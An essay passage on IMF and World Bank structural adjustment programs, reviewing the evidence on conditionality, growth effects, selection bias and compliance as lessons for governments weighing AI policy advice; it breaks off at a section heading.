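# What structural adjustment teaches about deferring to AI policy advice

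## Adjustment programs and the question of deferring to AI

Structural adjustment refers to economic reforms, such as budget cuts, trade opening and privatization, that governments adopted in return for loans from the International Monetary Fund (IMF) or the World Bank. Each loan belonged to a program, an agreed package of money, policies and targets. The lenders paid out the money only as the borrower carried out the policies, a rule called conditionality. According to the economist John Lodewijks in *Structural Adjustment*, the two institutions made 958 such loans to developing countries between 1980 and 1998, including thirty to Argentina.

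The ministers who signed structural adjustment agreements were often advised by lenders with more economists, more data and more experience of financial crises than their own ministries, and they could not always check the lenders' forecasts. Governments that ask AI systems for policy advice are now in a similar position and must decide how far to follow advice they cannot fully check. Structural adjustment offers unusually good evidence on this question because it went on for decades in dozens of countries and the lenders' own evaluators studied what went wrong.

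### Why governments borrowed

The IMF lends to countries that are running short of foreign currency. Its loans let them rebuild their reserves, steady their exchange rates and keep paying for imports, according to a summary from Ireland's parliament, the Oireachtas (2008). The political scientist Jacqueline Best (2014) writes in *What came before* that the World Bank, by contrast, lent mostly for particular projects such as roads, power plants and farming schemes until the end of the 1970s.

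That changed on February 5, 1980, when the Bank's president, Robert McNamara, won his board's approval for the structural adjustment loan. *What did structural adjustment adjust?* (Easterly 2004) reports that McNamara and his head of operations, Ernest Stern, had worked out the outline on a flight to Belgrade the previous September. Oil prices had just jumped for the second time in a decade, and many poor countries were spending far more abroad than they earned there. The new loans would help them close that gap over three to five years while keeping their economies growing. *A Quantitative Appraisal of Adjustment Lending* (Balassa 1993) lists Bolivia, Kenya, the Philippines, Senegal and Turkey as the first recipients that year.

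The debt crisis then made a new instrument common. During the 1970s large American banks took deposits from oil exporters and lent the money to Latin America at interest rates close to zero after inflation. The region's total debt rose from $29 billion in 1970 to $327 billion in 1982, according to Sims and Romero's *Latin American Debt Crisis of the 1980s*. By then the United States and Europe had raised interest rates to fight inflation, and the world economy was in recession. In August 1982 Mexico's finance minister told American officials and the head of the IMF that his country could no longer service its debt of $80 billion. Sixteen Latin American countries and eleven others eventually rescheduled their debts.

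Commercial banks stopped making new loans, so the IMF and other official lenders stepped in. They lent the debtors enough to pay the interest on their old loans, though not the principal, and in return the debtors promised to reform their economies and eliminate their budget deficits. The rescue also helped the banks. In 1982 the nine largest American lenders held Latin American debt worth 176 percent of their capital, and Sims and Romero describe the solvency of the financial system as the chief concern in the United States. Debtor governments were therefore taking advice from people who were also concerned about the creditors.

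The Bank had a diagnosis of Africa's economic problems as well as money to lend. Stern commissioned a report from the economist Elliot Berg, who in 1981 blamed much of the continent's weakness on state control of trade, prices and exchange rates. The Bank's senior staff also promised their board that they would reserve adjustment loans for countries that already had IMF programs. In *Africa and the making of adjustment*, Howard Stein writes that an IMF agreement soon became a condition for Bank loans and for aid from individual governments. Stein is a severe critic of adjustment, but Easterly also notes that IMF loans were often a prerequisite for the Bank's. A government that disagreed with the IMF's diagnosis had few other lenders to turn to.

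### How a program runs

A program begins when a government asks for one. IMF staff then visit on a mission, review the figures with officials and negotiate policies. If the two sides agree, they announce a staff-level agreement, which has no force until the IMF's Executive Board approves it. ThePrint reports that talks on Pakistan's 2024 loan took place in Islamabad in May, a 37-month arrangement worth about $7 billion was announced in July, and the package followed in September.

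The government sets out its promises in a letter of intent. Under the IMF's 2002 *Guidelines on Conditionality*, the borrower prepares this letter "with the cooperation and assistance of the Fund staff" and has primary responsibility for choosing its own policies. The IMF calls a government's own commitment to a program "ownership." A letter of intent is weak evidence of ownership because a reader cannot tell which sentences came from the ministry and which came from the visiting IMF staff.

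The IMF's guide to conditionality describes several kinds of conditions. Prior actions are steps a government must take before the board approves a loan or completes a review. Quantitative performance criteria are numerical limits, for instance on the budget deficit or borrowing from the central bank. A country that breaches one needs a waiver from the board, which grants it only if it believes the program will still succeed. Structural benchmarks cover reforms that are harder to measure, such as reorganizing a state company. Indicative targets are looser numerical goals that staff use when the outlook is very uncertain. Missing a benchmark or an indicative target does not by itself stop the money.

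The board normally reviews a program every six months and releases the next installment if it is satisfied. *The IMF programme cycle* (2007), by the Bretton Woods Project, a group that monitors the IMF and World Bank, follows Uruguay and Mozambique through 2006. Review missions usually bring six or seven staff for up to several weeks. Uruguay received four, and at the end of the year its government canceled the arrangement and repaid everything. Mozambique had two review missions, three resident advisers on fiscal matters and one on statistics. Another six missions gave technical help on subjects that included the budget, tax policy and the consumer price index, so the IMF was helping to produce some of the numbers by which it would judge the program.

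From the 1950s to the late 1970s, IMF programs relied on a short list of monetary and, later, fiscal targets. Best quotes a staff report from that era warning that budget conditions might look like a judgment on a member's priorities. That reluctance faded in the 1980s, when the IMF and the World Bank began to set conditions on taxes, prices, privatization and labor markets. By Best's figures, the Bank's 1980 loan to Senegal carried 32 conditions, and by 1990 the average was 56.

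### The policies and the agreement behind them

Côte d'Ivoire's first adjustment loan, in 1981, was typical of the loans that followed. The government promised to save more, reorganize state enterprises and agricultural planning, let world prices guide investment, and encourage exports. IMF programs focused on cutting deficits, lowering inflation and devaluing the currency. This could mean higher interest rates and taxes, lower public spending and an end to subsidies on everyday goods.

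In 1990 the economist John Williamson published a summary of what "most of official Washington" thought Latin American countries should do. He called it the Washington Consensus. As Williamson (2000) restates it in *What Should the World Bank Think about the Washington Consensus?*, the list had ten points:

1. Fiscal discipline
2. Public spending redirected toward primary health care, primary education and infrastructure
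3. Tax reform, with lower marginal rates and a broader base
4. Interest rates set by markets
5. A competitive exchange rate
6. Freer trade
7. Openness to foreign direct investment
8. Privatization
9. Deregulation, in the sense of removing barriers to entry and exit
10. Secure property rights

Williamson thought economists widely accepted the first three points on the list, but that the other seven had all stirred some controversy. He came to think he had misreported the consensus in the fifth, because most economists in Washington already preferred either firmly fixed or freely floating exchange rates. He also conceded that the fourth had neglected bank supervision. He had deliberately left out the free movement of capital across borders because he saw no consensus on it. The Washington institutions promoted it in the 1990s anyway, and Williamson considered it the main reason the 1997 East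 Asian crisis spread beyond Thailand.

He also complained that people had turned his list into a label for the belief that markets can handle everything. He reports that the way the lenders bargained may be part of the reason. The economist Ravi Kanbur argued that staff at the two institutions asked for more liberalization than they expected to get, as a negotiating tactic. If Kanbur is right, a minister who took the advice at face value would have liberalized more than the lenders expected.

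Economists were close to unanimous on some questions. According to the St. Louis Fed (2000), more than 90 percent of respondents to a 1990 survey agreed that tariffs and import quotas usually reduce general economic welfare, and a 1976 survey found much the same. Rodrik (2003) judges in *Economic Reform Without Rules of Thumb* that economists probably had more say over development policy in those years than at any other time.

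It is less clear how useful that agreement was to a borrower. Dani Rodrik, writing for the World Economic Forum (2014), accepts consensus when it rests on evidence about a particular episode, but worries when economists apply one model everywhere even though its key assumptions fail in many countries. The survey question has this weakness, since "usually" leaves open whether Senegal in 1980 was a usual case. Professional opinion also changes. *Consensus among economists 2020* (Geide-Stevenson and La Parra Perez, 2021) compared four decades of surveys and found that American economists now embrace an active role for fiscal policy in a way they did not in earlier rounds.

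Much of the dissent at the time came from outside finance ministries. Richard Jolly, a deputy director of the UN children's agency UNICEF, argued in the mid-1980s that programs should explicitly aim to protect the nutrition and basic services of the poor. He and two colleagues developed the case in *Adjustment with a Human Face Volume 1* (Cornia, Jolly and Stewart, 1987). The UN Economic Commission for Africa objected to the diagnosis itself. Its *African Alternative to Structural Adjustment Programmes (AA-SAP)* traced poverty and food shortages to the structure of African production and technology, which it said adjustment policy had ignored. African governments endorsed that alternative in July 1989 through the Organization of African Unity's *Resolution on the African Alternative Framework for Structural Adjustment Programmes*, which also accepted that African countries "must continue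 to adjust their economies." Neither Jolly nor the African ministers denied that the deficits had to shrink, but they disputed how to shrink them and who should bear the burden.

### Degrees of deference

Deference means adopting an adviser's conclusion because of who gave it, without being able to check the reasons. A minister who studies the IMF's case for devaluation, finds it sound and devalues is not deferring. A minister who thinks the case is wrong but devalues to get the loan is complying rather than deferring, and the lenders could pay for compliance.

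Deference also comes in degrees. Suppose a finance ministry expects the economy to grow by 1 percent next year, and an adviser with a better reputation forecasts 4 percent. The ministry can treat the advice as evidence and move its own estimate part of the way toward 4, depending on how accurate the adviser has been before. It can follow the advice by default, budgeting for 4 unless an official gives a specific reason not to. Or it can be bound by the advice, having given up the choice beforehand, so that it must budget for 4 even if all its officials think the number is wrong.

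All of these occur in dealings with the IMF. The IMF regularly consults with every member, whether or not it borrows, and governments may weigh the resulting advice as they like. Loan programs bind governments, though less tightly than a treaty. The IMF's guidelines state that its arrangements "are not international agreements," so a government that breaks its promises risks losing the next installment but can walk away, as Uruguay did. That freedom is of little use to a country with no other lender. Following by default is easiest to see among third parties. Easterly cites a 2002 report by the Independent Evaluation Office, the IMF's internal evaluator, which found that other lenders and rich governments had pressed the IMF to stay involved with borrowers because they wanted its seal of approval.

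AI policy advice means the drafts, lists of options, forecasts and simulations that officials get from language models, which are AI systems trained on large amounts of text to answer questions and carry out tasks in words. An official might ask for a memo on fuel subsidies, a forecast of inflation, or a simulation of how households would respond to a new tax. The model usually gives reasons for its answer, but these may not reflect how it reached that answer, and the official may be unable to test them. No loan depends on following the advice, but a government could still bind itself to it, for example by writing a model's forecast into a budget rule. Busy officials are probably more likely to stop checking advice that has mostly been fine and drift into following it by default.

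### Causes of error and a disputed verdict

Expert advice can go wrong in several ways that need different remedies. The economic model behind it may be misspecified, meaning that its structure or assumptions contain an error that more data of the same kind will not remove. The experts may also fall into groupthink, the tendency of a cohesive, similar group to leave its basic premises unchallenged. A second opinion helps little if the second adviser shares those premises. Finally, the advisers may hear too little from the people harmed by the policies they recommend. Jolly, in *Recession, adjustment, and nutrition*, pointed out that figures on inflation and the balance of payments usually arrived within a month or two, while those on nutrition took a year or two, if anyone collected them.

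These faults are still under discussion at the IMF. Its 2026 review of conditionality proposes changes to make programs "more realistic." At a forum in April 2026, researchers and campaigners asked whether the institution learns from its own research. According to Bretton Woods Project's *The IMF Review of Conditionality* (2026), the forum's panel saw persistent gaps between that research and actual programs. Its examples included growth forecasts and fiscal multipliers, which measure how much output changes for each unit change in government spending or taxes.

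Whether adjustment "failed" depends on the standard used. The results were poor compared with what its sponsors promised, and Rodrik (2006), in *Goodbye Washington Consensus, Hello Washington Confusion?*, reports that proponents and critics agree on this. The World Bank itself said in 2002, in a passage Easterly quotes, that adjustment "often has contributed" to growth but that its performance had been "mixed." In *The Washington Consensus*, Birdsall, de la Torre and Valencia Caicedo discuss the explanation that the agenda was incomplete, with too little on volatility, technological innovation, institutions and inequality.

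A harder test is to compare how these countries did with how they would have done without the programs. Nobody can observe the second outcome, and studies that try to estimate it have found positive, zero and negative effects on growth. The estimates are difficult partly because of selection bias, since countries that enter programs are already in worse shape than those that do not. Easterly compares them to hospital patients, who are sicker than people in the street although hospitals did not make them ill. But he adds that repeated readmission is some reason to doubt the treatment, unless the cure needed many doses from the start. Côte d'Ivoire, for example, received 26 adjustment loans in two decades.

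## What the programs did to economic growth

Economists have been measuring the effect of IMF and World Bank programs on growth since the 1970s. They still disagree, in large part because selection bias can make a helpful program look harmful.

### How selection bias works

Suppose ten countries are in crisis and ten are calm. Without a program, the crisis countries would not grow at all and the calm ones would grow by 3 percent a year. A program always adds 1 percentage point to annual growth, and eight of the crisis countries sign up but only two of the calm ones do. The program countries then grow by 1.6 percent on average (eight at 1 percent and two at 4), while the others average 2.4 percent (two at zero and eight at 3). Someone who compared the two groups would conclude that programs reduce annual growth by 0.8 points, when they actually raise it by 1 point.

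The obvious remedy, called matching, is to compare crisis countries only with other crisis countries, and calm ones with calm ones, which gives the right answer in the example. Researchers usually estimate how likely each country was to enter a program, given its income, deficits, reserves and recent growth, and then compare participants with non-participants that had similar odds. But they can match only on what they can measure. If the crisis countries that stayed out had more capable finance ministries, the comparison would still be misleading.

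Selection can also make a program look more effective than it was. *Are IMF Rescue Packages Effective?* (Kuruc, 2021) shows that growth usually falls in the years before an emergency IMF loan, bottoms out around the time of the loan, and then rebounds. Growth follows much the same pattern around financial crises in general, so some of these countries would have recovered anyway. Someone who simply compared growth before and after the loan would credit the IMF with the whole rebound.

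Simple comparisons usually found no effect on growth. *IMF Programs and Economic Growth in the DRC* (2020) lists 17 results from studies that compared countries before and after a program, or with and without one. Twelve showed no effect, four a positive effect and one a negative effect.

### Countries that kept borrowing

Most of this research treats each loan as a separate event, but Easterly looked at countries that borrowed repeatedly. Argentina received 30 loans, and Côte d'Ivoire and Ghana received 26 each. Between 1980 and 1999, the twenty heaviest borrowers averaged 19 loans and spent about two-thirds of the time under IMF programs. Their income per person grew by 0.1 percent a year after their first loan, compared with 0.3 percent for developing countries as a whole, and their average inflation and deficits were similar to those of other developing countries. None of the twenty had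 both respectable growth and a stable economy. Pakistan grew fastest, at 2.7 percent a year per person, but ran large budget deficits throughout and ended the period in a debt crisis. Zambia had 18 loans, and its income per person shrank by 2.1 percent a year.

Repeated lending changes the selection problem. The lenders did not cause the crisis that led to a country's first loan, but by the tenth loan the state of the economy partly reflects the previous nine. Easterly tested whether countries improved as their loans added up, as they should have if adjustment simply took many loans to work. He counted an economy as severely distorted if, for example, its inflation was above 40 percent or its currency was more than 40 percent overvalued. About half of the borrowers were severely distorted, however many loans they had already received. Such distortions became rarer across the developing world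 during these years, but countries with ten loans improved no more than countries with few or none.

Governments may have needed new loans because they had not carried out the conditions of the old ones. In that case the advice would not be to blame, but this would not explain why the lenders kept lending. Bad luck does not explain much, because the prices of these countries' exports fell relative to the prices of their imports by about 0.5 percent a year, the same as in other developing countries.

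Easterly also tried to isolate the effect of the loans with instrumental variables. An instrument affects a country's growth only through the number of loans it gets, so it works a little like a lottery. He used signs of political favor, such as UN votes alongside the big shareholders, American military aid and a French colonial past. Mobutu's Zaire, a Western ally, got nine adjustment loans despite what Easterly calls an abysmal policy record. The estimated effect on growth was positive but tiny, and he could not distinguish it from zero. His instruments explained only about a quarter of the variation in lending, so the test could easily have missed a moderate effect. The results for policy were also fragile, since Easterly's 2002 working paper reported small improvements in some economic policies but the published version found none.

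### Why the studies disagree

In *IMF Programs* (2005), Barro and Lee used similar instruments: UN voting and trade with the United States, France, Germany and the United Kingdom. They found that larger IMF loans had no clear relation to growth in the same five years but reduced it in the next five. The weak point is their assumption that political friendship affects growth only through the IMF. A country that votes and trades with the United States may also get more aid and investment from it.

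Dreher (2004) pointed out that the IMF can affect growth through its money, its conditions and its advice, and that nobody had separated these channels. According to a summary in Newiak and Willems's *Evaluating the Impact of Non-Financial IMF Programs Using the Synthetic Control Method* (2017), the final version of his study, from 2006, found that programs lowered growth but that governments could reduce the harm by complying with the conditions. This is weak evidence in favor of the advice, since following bad advice more closely should make things worse. But governments also find it easier to meet their targets when their economies are doing well, which could explain the same finding.

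Researchers using selection models first model which countries enter a program, then use that model to correct the growth estimate. If countries that enter for unexplained reasons also tend to grow slowly for unexplained reasons, the correction attributes that part of the slow growth to selection rather than to the program. Przeworski and Vreeland, in *The Effect of IMF Programs on Economic Growth* (2000), modeled both the government's decision and the IMF's, because a program needs the consent of both. They concluded that growth was lower while a country was in a program, and that countries grew faster after leaving, but no faster than if they had never joined.

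Bas and Stone thought this left out how governments and the IMF anticipate each other's choices. Their model in *Adverse selection and growth under IMF programs* (2014) includes this and produces the opposite result. In their estimates for 104 countries between 1970 and 2008, programs added between 1.4 and 3.5 percentage points to annual growth, and the gain rose with the number of years spent under them. The governments most eager to join gained least. Both teams were correcting for the same bias, so whether programs appear to help or hurt growth seems to depend heavily on assumptions about why governments and the IMF make agreements.

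Studies that use matching have tended to find neutral or positive effects on growth. Hutchison's *Selection Bias and the Output Costs of IMF Programs* (2004), which covers 455 programs in 25 countries, found no effect. Hutchison and Noy's *Macroeconomic effects of IMF-sponsored programs in Latin America* (2003) traced the usual finding of short-run losses entirely to Latin America. A minister in Africa or Asia therefore had less reason to fear a program than the worldwide average implied.

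Kuruc used a newer method called synthetic control, which compares each program country with a weighted average of countries that had no program. If a mix of 60 percent of one country and 40 percent of another matches the borrower's growth before its crisis, the same mix provides an estimate of how the borrower would have grown afterwards without the IMF. Kuruc did this for 118 banking, currency and debt crises between 1970 and 2013, using only crises of the same type in which the IMF had not stepped in as comparisons. In the third year after a crisis, GDP was about 2.8 percent higher with the IMF than without it. The gap had roughly closed by the sixth year. Over the whole recovery, the extra output added up to 8.7 percent of a year's GDP, while the loans averaged 3.3 percent.

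The IMF is supposed to lend only to countries that can repay, so it might have chosen countries that were about to recover. Kuruc checked this against the IMF's own forecasts and found that they were little help in predicting which recoveries would be unusually strong, so the IMF probably could not have identified those countries in advance. This does not rule out selection by governments, which may know things about their own plans that the IMF does not.

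Kuruc also found no relation between a rescue's success and the number or strictness of its conditions, though he considers this evidence weaker than his main result. If this finding is right, the money helped and the policy advice added little, which would also explain why the benefit faded within a few years.

### The IMF's own evaluation

The IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *Growth and Adjustment in IMF-Supported Programs* (2021) is more favorable. It covers loans approved between 2008 and 2019, long after the era of structural adjustment. It used a form of matching on 152 countries and estimated that completed programs raised annual growth by about 0.7 percentage points, and by 1.1 points in low-income countries.

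The evaluators found smaller gains when they included programs that had gone off track, and they took this as evidence that carrying out a program matters. It may, but programs also tend to collapse when the economy does, so an estimate based only on completed programs leaves out many bad outcomes. A government deciding whether to sign cannot know whether it will finish, so the figures that include abandoned programs are a better guide.

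The evaluators also found no "consistent bias towards excessive austerity." Outside of crises, output under most programs was roughly what its past record and conditions abroad would predict. *Findings, Lessons, and Recommendations*, the closing chapter of the same IMF Independent Evaluation Office evaluation, reports that the IMF tended to relax its fiscal targets when growth disappointed and tighten them when governments had missed earlier ones. Growth still fell short of the IMF's projections. Programs that lent on ordinary terms relied heavily on spending cuts, and health and education spending did not rise significantly in either type of program.

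Bretton Woods Project's *Independent Evaluation Office downplays IMF's promotion of austerity whilst civil society warns* (2021) objects that the evaluators cleared the IMF of "excessive" austerity only because they judged that the cuts had not hurt growth. The objection is reasonable, since a cut can close a clinic without reducing GDP.

### Advice without a loan

Most of these studies mix the effects of advice with the effects of money. Newiak and Willems, two economists at the IMF, separated the two by studying the Policy Support Instrument, which the IMF introduced in October 2005. This program has targets, reviews and board approval but no loan. It was open to low-income countries that had no immediate need for foreign currency but wanted the IMF's endorsement. Seven African countries had adopted it by the time of the study.

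Newiak and Willems built a synthetic twin for each country from a pool of 39 developing countries that they classified as having had no IMF program between 1992 and 2016. Each twin matched its country's earlier income and, as far as possible, its investment, trade, schooling and mix of industries. The table shows how much each country's growth and inflation then differed from its twin's, in percentage points a year.

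| Country | Growth in income per person | Inflation |
|---|---|---|
| Cabo Verde | +0.5 | −3.3 |
| Mozambique | +1.7 | −8.3 |
| Nigeria | +3.0 | −1.5 |
| Rwanda | +1.2 | −3.3 |
| Senegal | +0.6 | −2.2 |
| Tanzania | +1.1 | −5.4 |
| Uganda | +1.2 | +4.3 |

The typical country gained about 1 percentage point of growth and had about 3 points less inflation. Uganda was the exception on inflation. It was also the only one of the seven countries to fail a review, in 2011, when the IMF's board complained about its extra spending.

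This is the closest thing in the literature to a test of the advice itself, and the result is positive, but the evidence is weak. Newiak and Willems had too few well-matched countries to calculate how likely such gains were to arise by chance, so they rely on all seven growth estimates being positive. If the estimates were independent coin tosses, the odds of that would be 1 in 128. But they are far from independent, because the Democratic Republic of the Congo makes up between 20 and 85 percent of the twin in six of the seven comparisons. A run of bad years there could make six other countries look successful. Newiak and Willems report that the gains remain, except in Cabo Verde, when they leave out the country with the most weight in each twin, but the matches then become considerably worse. It is also doubtful that Congo belongs in the comparison group, since the IMF approved loans to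 it in 2002 and 2009.

Another difficulty is that six of the seven countries had borrowed from the IMF before. If ordinary loan programs hold growth back, part of the gain might come from leaving those programs. Newiak and Willems answer that Nigeria, which never drew on an IMF loan in this period, gained the most. But Nigeria's program lasted only from 2005 to 2007, while the comparison runs to 2015.

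The study's design also cannot separate the effect of the IMF's advice from the effect of its approval. Foreign investment rose in most of the countries, while total investment showed no clear change. Foreign investors may have been responding to the IMF's endorsement, regardless of what it advised. Governments that volunteer for supervision without being paid for it probably already believe in the policies. The study therefore offers some evidence about advice to governments committed to the policies, but much less about advice to a government that signs because it needs the cash.

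In an appendix, Newiak and Willems used matching to examine ordinary IMF programs in low-income countries. They estimated that the programs reduced growth by about 1.2 percentage points a year between 1980 and 2015. For 2000 to 2015 alone, the estimated reduction was 0.3 points, which they could not distinguish from zero. They suggest that programs improved after the IMF's 1999 reforms. That is possible, but the later estimate is too imprecise to rule out no improvement.

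### Averaging the evidence

In *IMF Programs and Economic Growth*, Balima and Sokolova (2020) collected 994 estimates from 36 studies. The average estimate was that programs raised growth by 0.36 percentage points, but the estimates varied widely, with a standard deviation of 1.47 points, about four times the average. The median estimate was only 0.04 points.

Some of the spread in the estimates follows a pattern. Studies that used matching gave higher estimates than those that used other methods. Estimates were also higher with more recent data and longer time horizons, although only 60 had a horizon of ten years or more. They were higher for cheap loans to poor countries than for loans on ordinary terms. Studies by IMF staff reported somewhat larger benefits than studies by outsiders, even after Balima and Sokolova allowed for differences in data and method.

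In *IMF Programs and Growth* (July 2026), Fernández Salguero reanalyzed the same data and argued that the positive average was not robust. One study contributed 120 estimates, while several contributed only one. Estimates from the same study usually share countries, years and assumptions, so those 120 provide much less independent evidence than 120 separate experiments would. When Fernández Salguero combined each study's estimates into one, allowing for moderate overlap among them, the average fell to about 0.1 points, with an uncertainty range of −0.08 to 0.26. The five studies with the strongest designs averaged almost exactly zero.

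This does not prove that programs have no effect. The same calculation rules out an average effect larger than about 0.3 points in either direction, but an extra 0.3 points a year would make a country 6 percent richer after two decades. Fernández Salguero graded the quality of the studies without a second reviewer and recommends that others check the grades. Two of the 36 entries have the same number of estimates, the same average and the same median, and appear to be one study counted twice.

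The pool also seems to leave out the best evidence on advice, which is the gains from programs without loans. The entry that appears to be Newiak and Willems's study contains two estimates, and their average exactly matches the average of the two figures in the appendix on ordinary programs.

### Investment and long-run growth

*Adjustment without Accumulation*, an April 2026 Boston University study by Daniel Rinner, Kevin Gallagher and Rebecca Ray, found that programs reduced investment in low- and middle-income countries between 1990 and 2024, although investment should rise if programs restore confidence. Two years after a country entered a program, investment was 14 percent lower than it would otherwise have been, and after five years it was more than 36 percent lower. The estimates for private investment were also negative after the first year, though less often statistically significant.

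Rinner and colleagues compared changes in investment in countries that entered programs with changes in countries that did not. This method works if investment in both groups would have followed the same trend without the programs, which is a strong assumption when one group is heading into a crisis. The size of the effect is also hard to reconcile with Kuruc's results. Investment is often a fifth or more of GDP, so a 36 percent fall would reduce GDP by at least 7 percent unless something else grew to replace it. The finding is a good reason to doubt that programs attract investment, but the exact figure needs confirmation.

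The best case for the reforms comes from studies that cover longer periods. In *The Washington Consensus Works* (2021), Kevin and Robin Grier studied the policies themselves rather than IMF programs. They identified 49 large and lasting moves toward freer markets between 1970 and 2015 and found that those countries were about 16 percent richer after ten years than they would otherwise have been. In *Washington Consensus Reforms and Economic Performance in Sub-Saharan Africa* (2021), Belinda Archibong, Brahima Coulibaly and Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala found that growth in the African countries that reformed declined in the 1980s and 1990s but picked up notably after 2000. Easterly's evaluation stopped in 1999, so it would have missed that recovery.

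Both studies have their own selection problem. The Griers counted only reforms that lasted, and governments are more likely to keep reforms that are going well. In Africa, the improvement after 2000 coincided with debt relief and higher commodity prices, so it is hard to say how much of it came from the reforms of the 1980s.

The IMF's Independent Evaluation Office found some evidence that the programs themselves helped growth over the long run. Of the 132 growth surges it counted between 1980 and 2017, each lasting at least eight years, 56 percent were associated with an IMF program. Countries that improved their policies were 10 to 20 percent more likely to have a surge afterward if they also had a program.

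These findings are compatible with Easterly's. He found that policies improved across the developing world, but no faster in countries with more loans. The reforms may have eventually raised growth even if the loans did little to cause them.

### What "failed" can fairly mean

Structural adjustment did not deliver what the lenders promised. Many countries were still borrowing long after the three to five years that McNamara had planned. In 1983 the World Bank's central projection was for income per person in developing countries to grow 3.3 percent a year until 1995, but Easterly found that none of the twenty heaviest borrowers reached that rate. Of the 18 poor countries that borrowed most often, 17 later qualified for international debt relief, compared with 8 of the 17 that borrowed less. Easterly defends this standard because it holds an institution to its own targets and does not let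 it blame events that nobody can observe.

The claim that programs made countries poorer than they would have been otherwise is much harder to defend. Some serious studies support it, others contradict it, and the average effect is probably close to zero. The evidence that the recommended policies were wrong in general is weaker still. A loan program may have failed because the government never carried out the policy, or because the policy took fifteen years to work.

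The lenders were also far too confident about their own record. In 1992 the World Bank estimated that adjustment lending had raised annual growth by four percentage points in middle-income countries and by two in poor ones. Easterly applied this estimate to Mexico, which received 20 loans and where income per person grew by 0.4 percent a year. If the estimate were right, Mexico's income per person would have shrunk by 3.6 percent a year for most of two decades without the loans. A minister who relied on the Bank's evaluation would have expected several times the average benefit that later studies found.

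## Whether governments followed the advice

Defenders of structural adjustment argue that the advice was sound and that the results were disappointing because governments did not carry it out. The growth studies cannot settle whether this is true, because a failing economy can itself make a program collapse. It helps to look at what the lenders asked for and how much of it governments did.

### What the conditions asked for

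A quantitative condition sets a result, such as a ceiling on the budget deficit, and in principle lets the government choose how to reach it. A structural condition specifies the means, such as selling the telephone company. For many years the IMF could make a structural reform a prior action, a performance criterion or a benchmark. According to *Structural Conditionality in IMF-Supported Programs* (Kincaid, 2018), the IMF dropped structural performance criteria in 2009, so a missed reform no longer requires a waiver.

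Kentikelenis, Stubbs and King (2016), in *IMF conditionality and development policy space, 1985–2014*, extracted 55,465 conditions from 4,590 loan documents covering 131 countries. IMF programs had very few structural conditions in the mid-1980s, but an average of about 16 a year by 1998–99. Counting conditions of every kind, the median was about 42 a year between 1996 and 2007. The number peaked at more than 140 in Russia in 1998 and in Ukraine in 1999. Mauritania spent 25 of the 30 years from 1985 to 2014 in IMF programs and accumulated 1,058 conditions.

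The conditions also spread into new areas. Between 1990 and 2004, more than 80 percent of programs included conditions on opening trade or finance, and in the mid- and late 1990s about 70 to 80 percent had at least one condition on state-owned companies. The IMF responded to criticism with a "streamlining initiative" in 2000. Structural conditions fell to around 12 a year, dropped sharply in 2008, and were back at 12 by 2014.

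These counts give a minor administrative step the same weight as a major law, a weakness Kentikelenis and colleagues acknowledge. In a reply to its evaluators, the IMF (2007) recalled that its directors considered such numbers "at best a crude metric."

### Compliance and lasting reform

The IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *Structural Conditionality in IMF-Supported Programs* (2007) graded 1,306 conditions from 43 programs by how much change each would bring if the government met it. Fewer than 5 percent would have brought lasting change by themselves, including a law allowing Moldova to privatize five wineries. Another 43 percent would have changed little or nothing, including a requirement that Lesotho appoint an "implementation manager." The rest were mostly one-off measures, such as raising a controlled price.

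Governments met 54 percent of the structural conditions on time, compared with more than 80 percent of the numerical targets. The 54 percent excludes prior actions, which governments meet almost by definition. They met fewer than a third of the most far-reaching conditions. They were no better at meeting conditions that required almost no change than at meeting one-off measures. Compliance was higher on taxes, budgets and banks than on privatization or the civil service. According to the evaluators, this is because finance ministries and central banks negotiate the programs and can deliver only what they control.

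Compliance has improved slightly since then. Kincaid puts it at 52 percent for 2003–07 and 57 percent for 2010–17, although these figures leave out programs that governments never completed. He also found that the number of conditions per review had fallen by a third, but reviews had become more frequent, so the number of conditions per program year had not changed.

The defenders are therefore right that governments did not follow much of the advice. But if this explains the poor results, reform should have gone further where governments complied. The evaluators checked what happened after each program in the areas its conditions covered. Reform continued in about 55 percent of these areas, stalled in almost 40 percent and went backward in a little over 5 percent. The figures were almost identical whether governments had met the conditions, met them late or in part, or missed them altogether.

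This test was rough because the evaluators counted any later reform in the same area, even if it had little to do with the original condition. They could therefore have missed a modest benefit from compliance. Still, it is hard to argue that better compliance would have transformed these countries, since so many of the conditions required only a plan or a draft law.

### Which governments reformed

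The World Bank's adjustment loans provide a better test of why some governments reformed and others did not. *What Explains the Success or Failure of Structural Adjustment Programmes?* (Dollar and Svensson, 2000) draws on a sample of 272 loans completed between 1980 and 1995, and studies the 220 that had enough political data. It relies on the Bank's own evaluators, who visited each country after the loan ended and rated the reform a success or a failure. They rated 36 percent as failures.

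Success here mainly means that the government carried out the reform, such as by selling the companies it had promised to sell, whether or not the economy grew. Three years after the loan closed, inflation had fallen by about 33 percentage points more under successful programs than under failed ones, and the budget balance had improved by 3.5 percent of GDP more. This is some evidence that the advice was good, although evaluators may have been more willing to call a reform successful when inflation was already falling. Their ratings also took into account whether the reform was well designed, so they do not measure implementation alone.

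Dollar and Svensson found that they could predict an adjustment program's success from a few facts about domestic politics. Elected governments did better than unelected ones, and new governments better than long-established ones. Frequent political crises and deep ethnic divisions made failure more likely. By their estimate, a newly elected government had a 95 percent chance of success, while an authoritarian leader who had been in power for 13 years had about 65 percent.

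A model using these facts alone predicted the outcome correctly 75 percent of the time. That is only 11 points better than predicting success for every loan, which would have been right 64 percent of the time. Dollar and Svensson tested the model on the same loans they had used to build it, which tends to overstate a model's accuracy.

The Bank's own efforts seemed to make no difference. Successful and failed loans were almost the same size and had almost the same number of conditions, 45 and 44 on average. Failed loans got more supervision, 101 weeks of staff time compared with 69, probably because the Bank tends to send more staff when a loan is in trouble. When Dollar and Svensson corrected for this, using instrumental variables such as a country's region and population, they found no relation between staff time and success.

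The corrected estimates are very imprecise, however. Before the correction, loans that the Bank had spent more time preparing did somewhat better, and the margin of error after it is wide enough to include a benefit of that size. Dollar and Svensson detected no effect from the Bank's effort, but their results don't rule one out.

Zambia illustrates Dollar and Svensson's argument. In the 1980s the Bank approved four adjustment loans worth $212 million to an unelected, long-standing government in an ethnically divided country. Evaluators rated three of the four as failures, but the Bank paid out more than 98 percent of the money. Dollar and Svensson conclude that lenders should look for governments that already want to reform, because lenders cannot create such governments.

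### Programs too ambitious to finish

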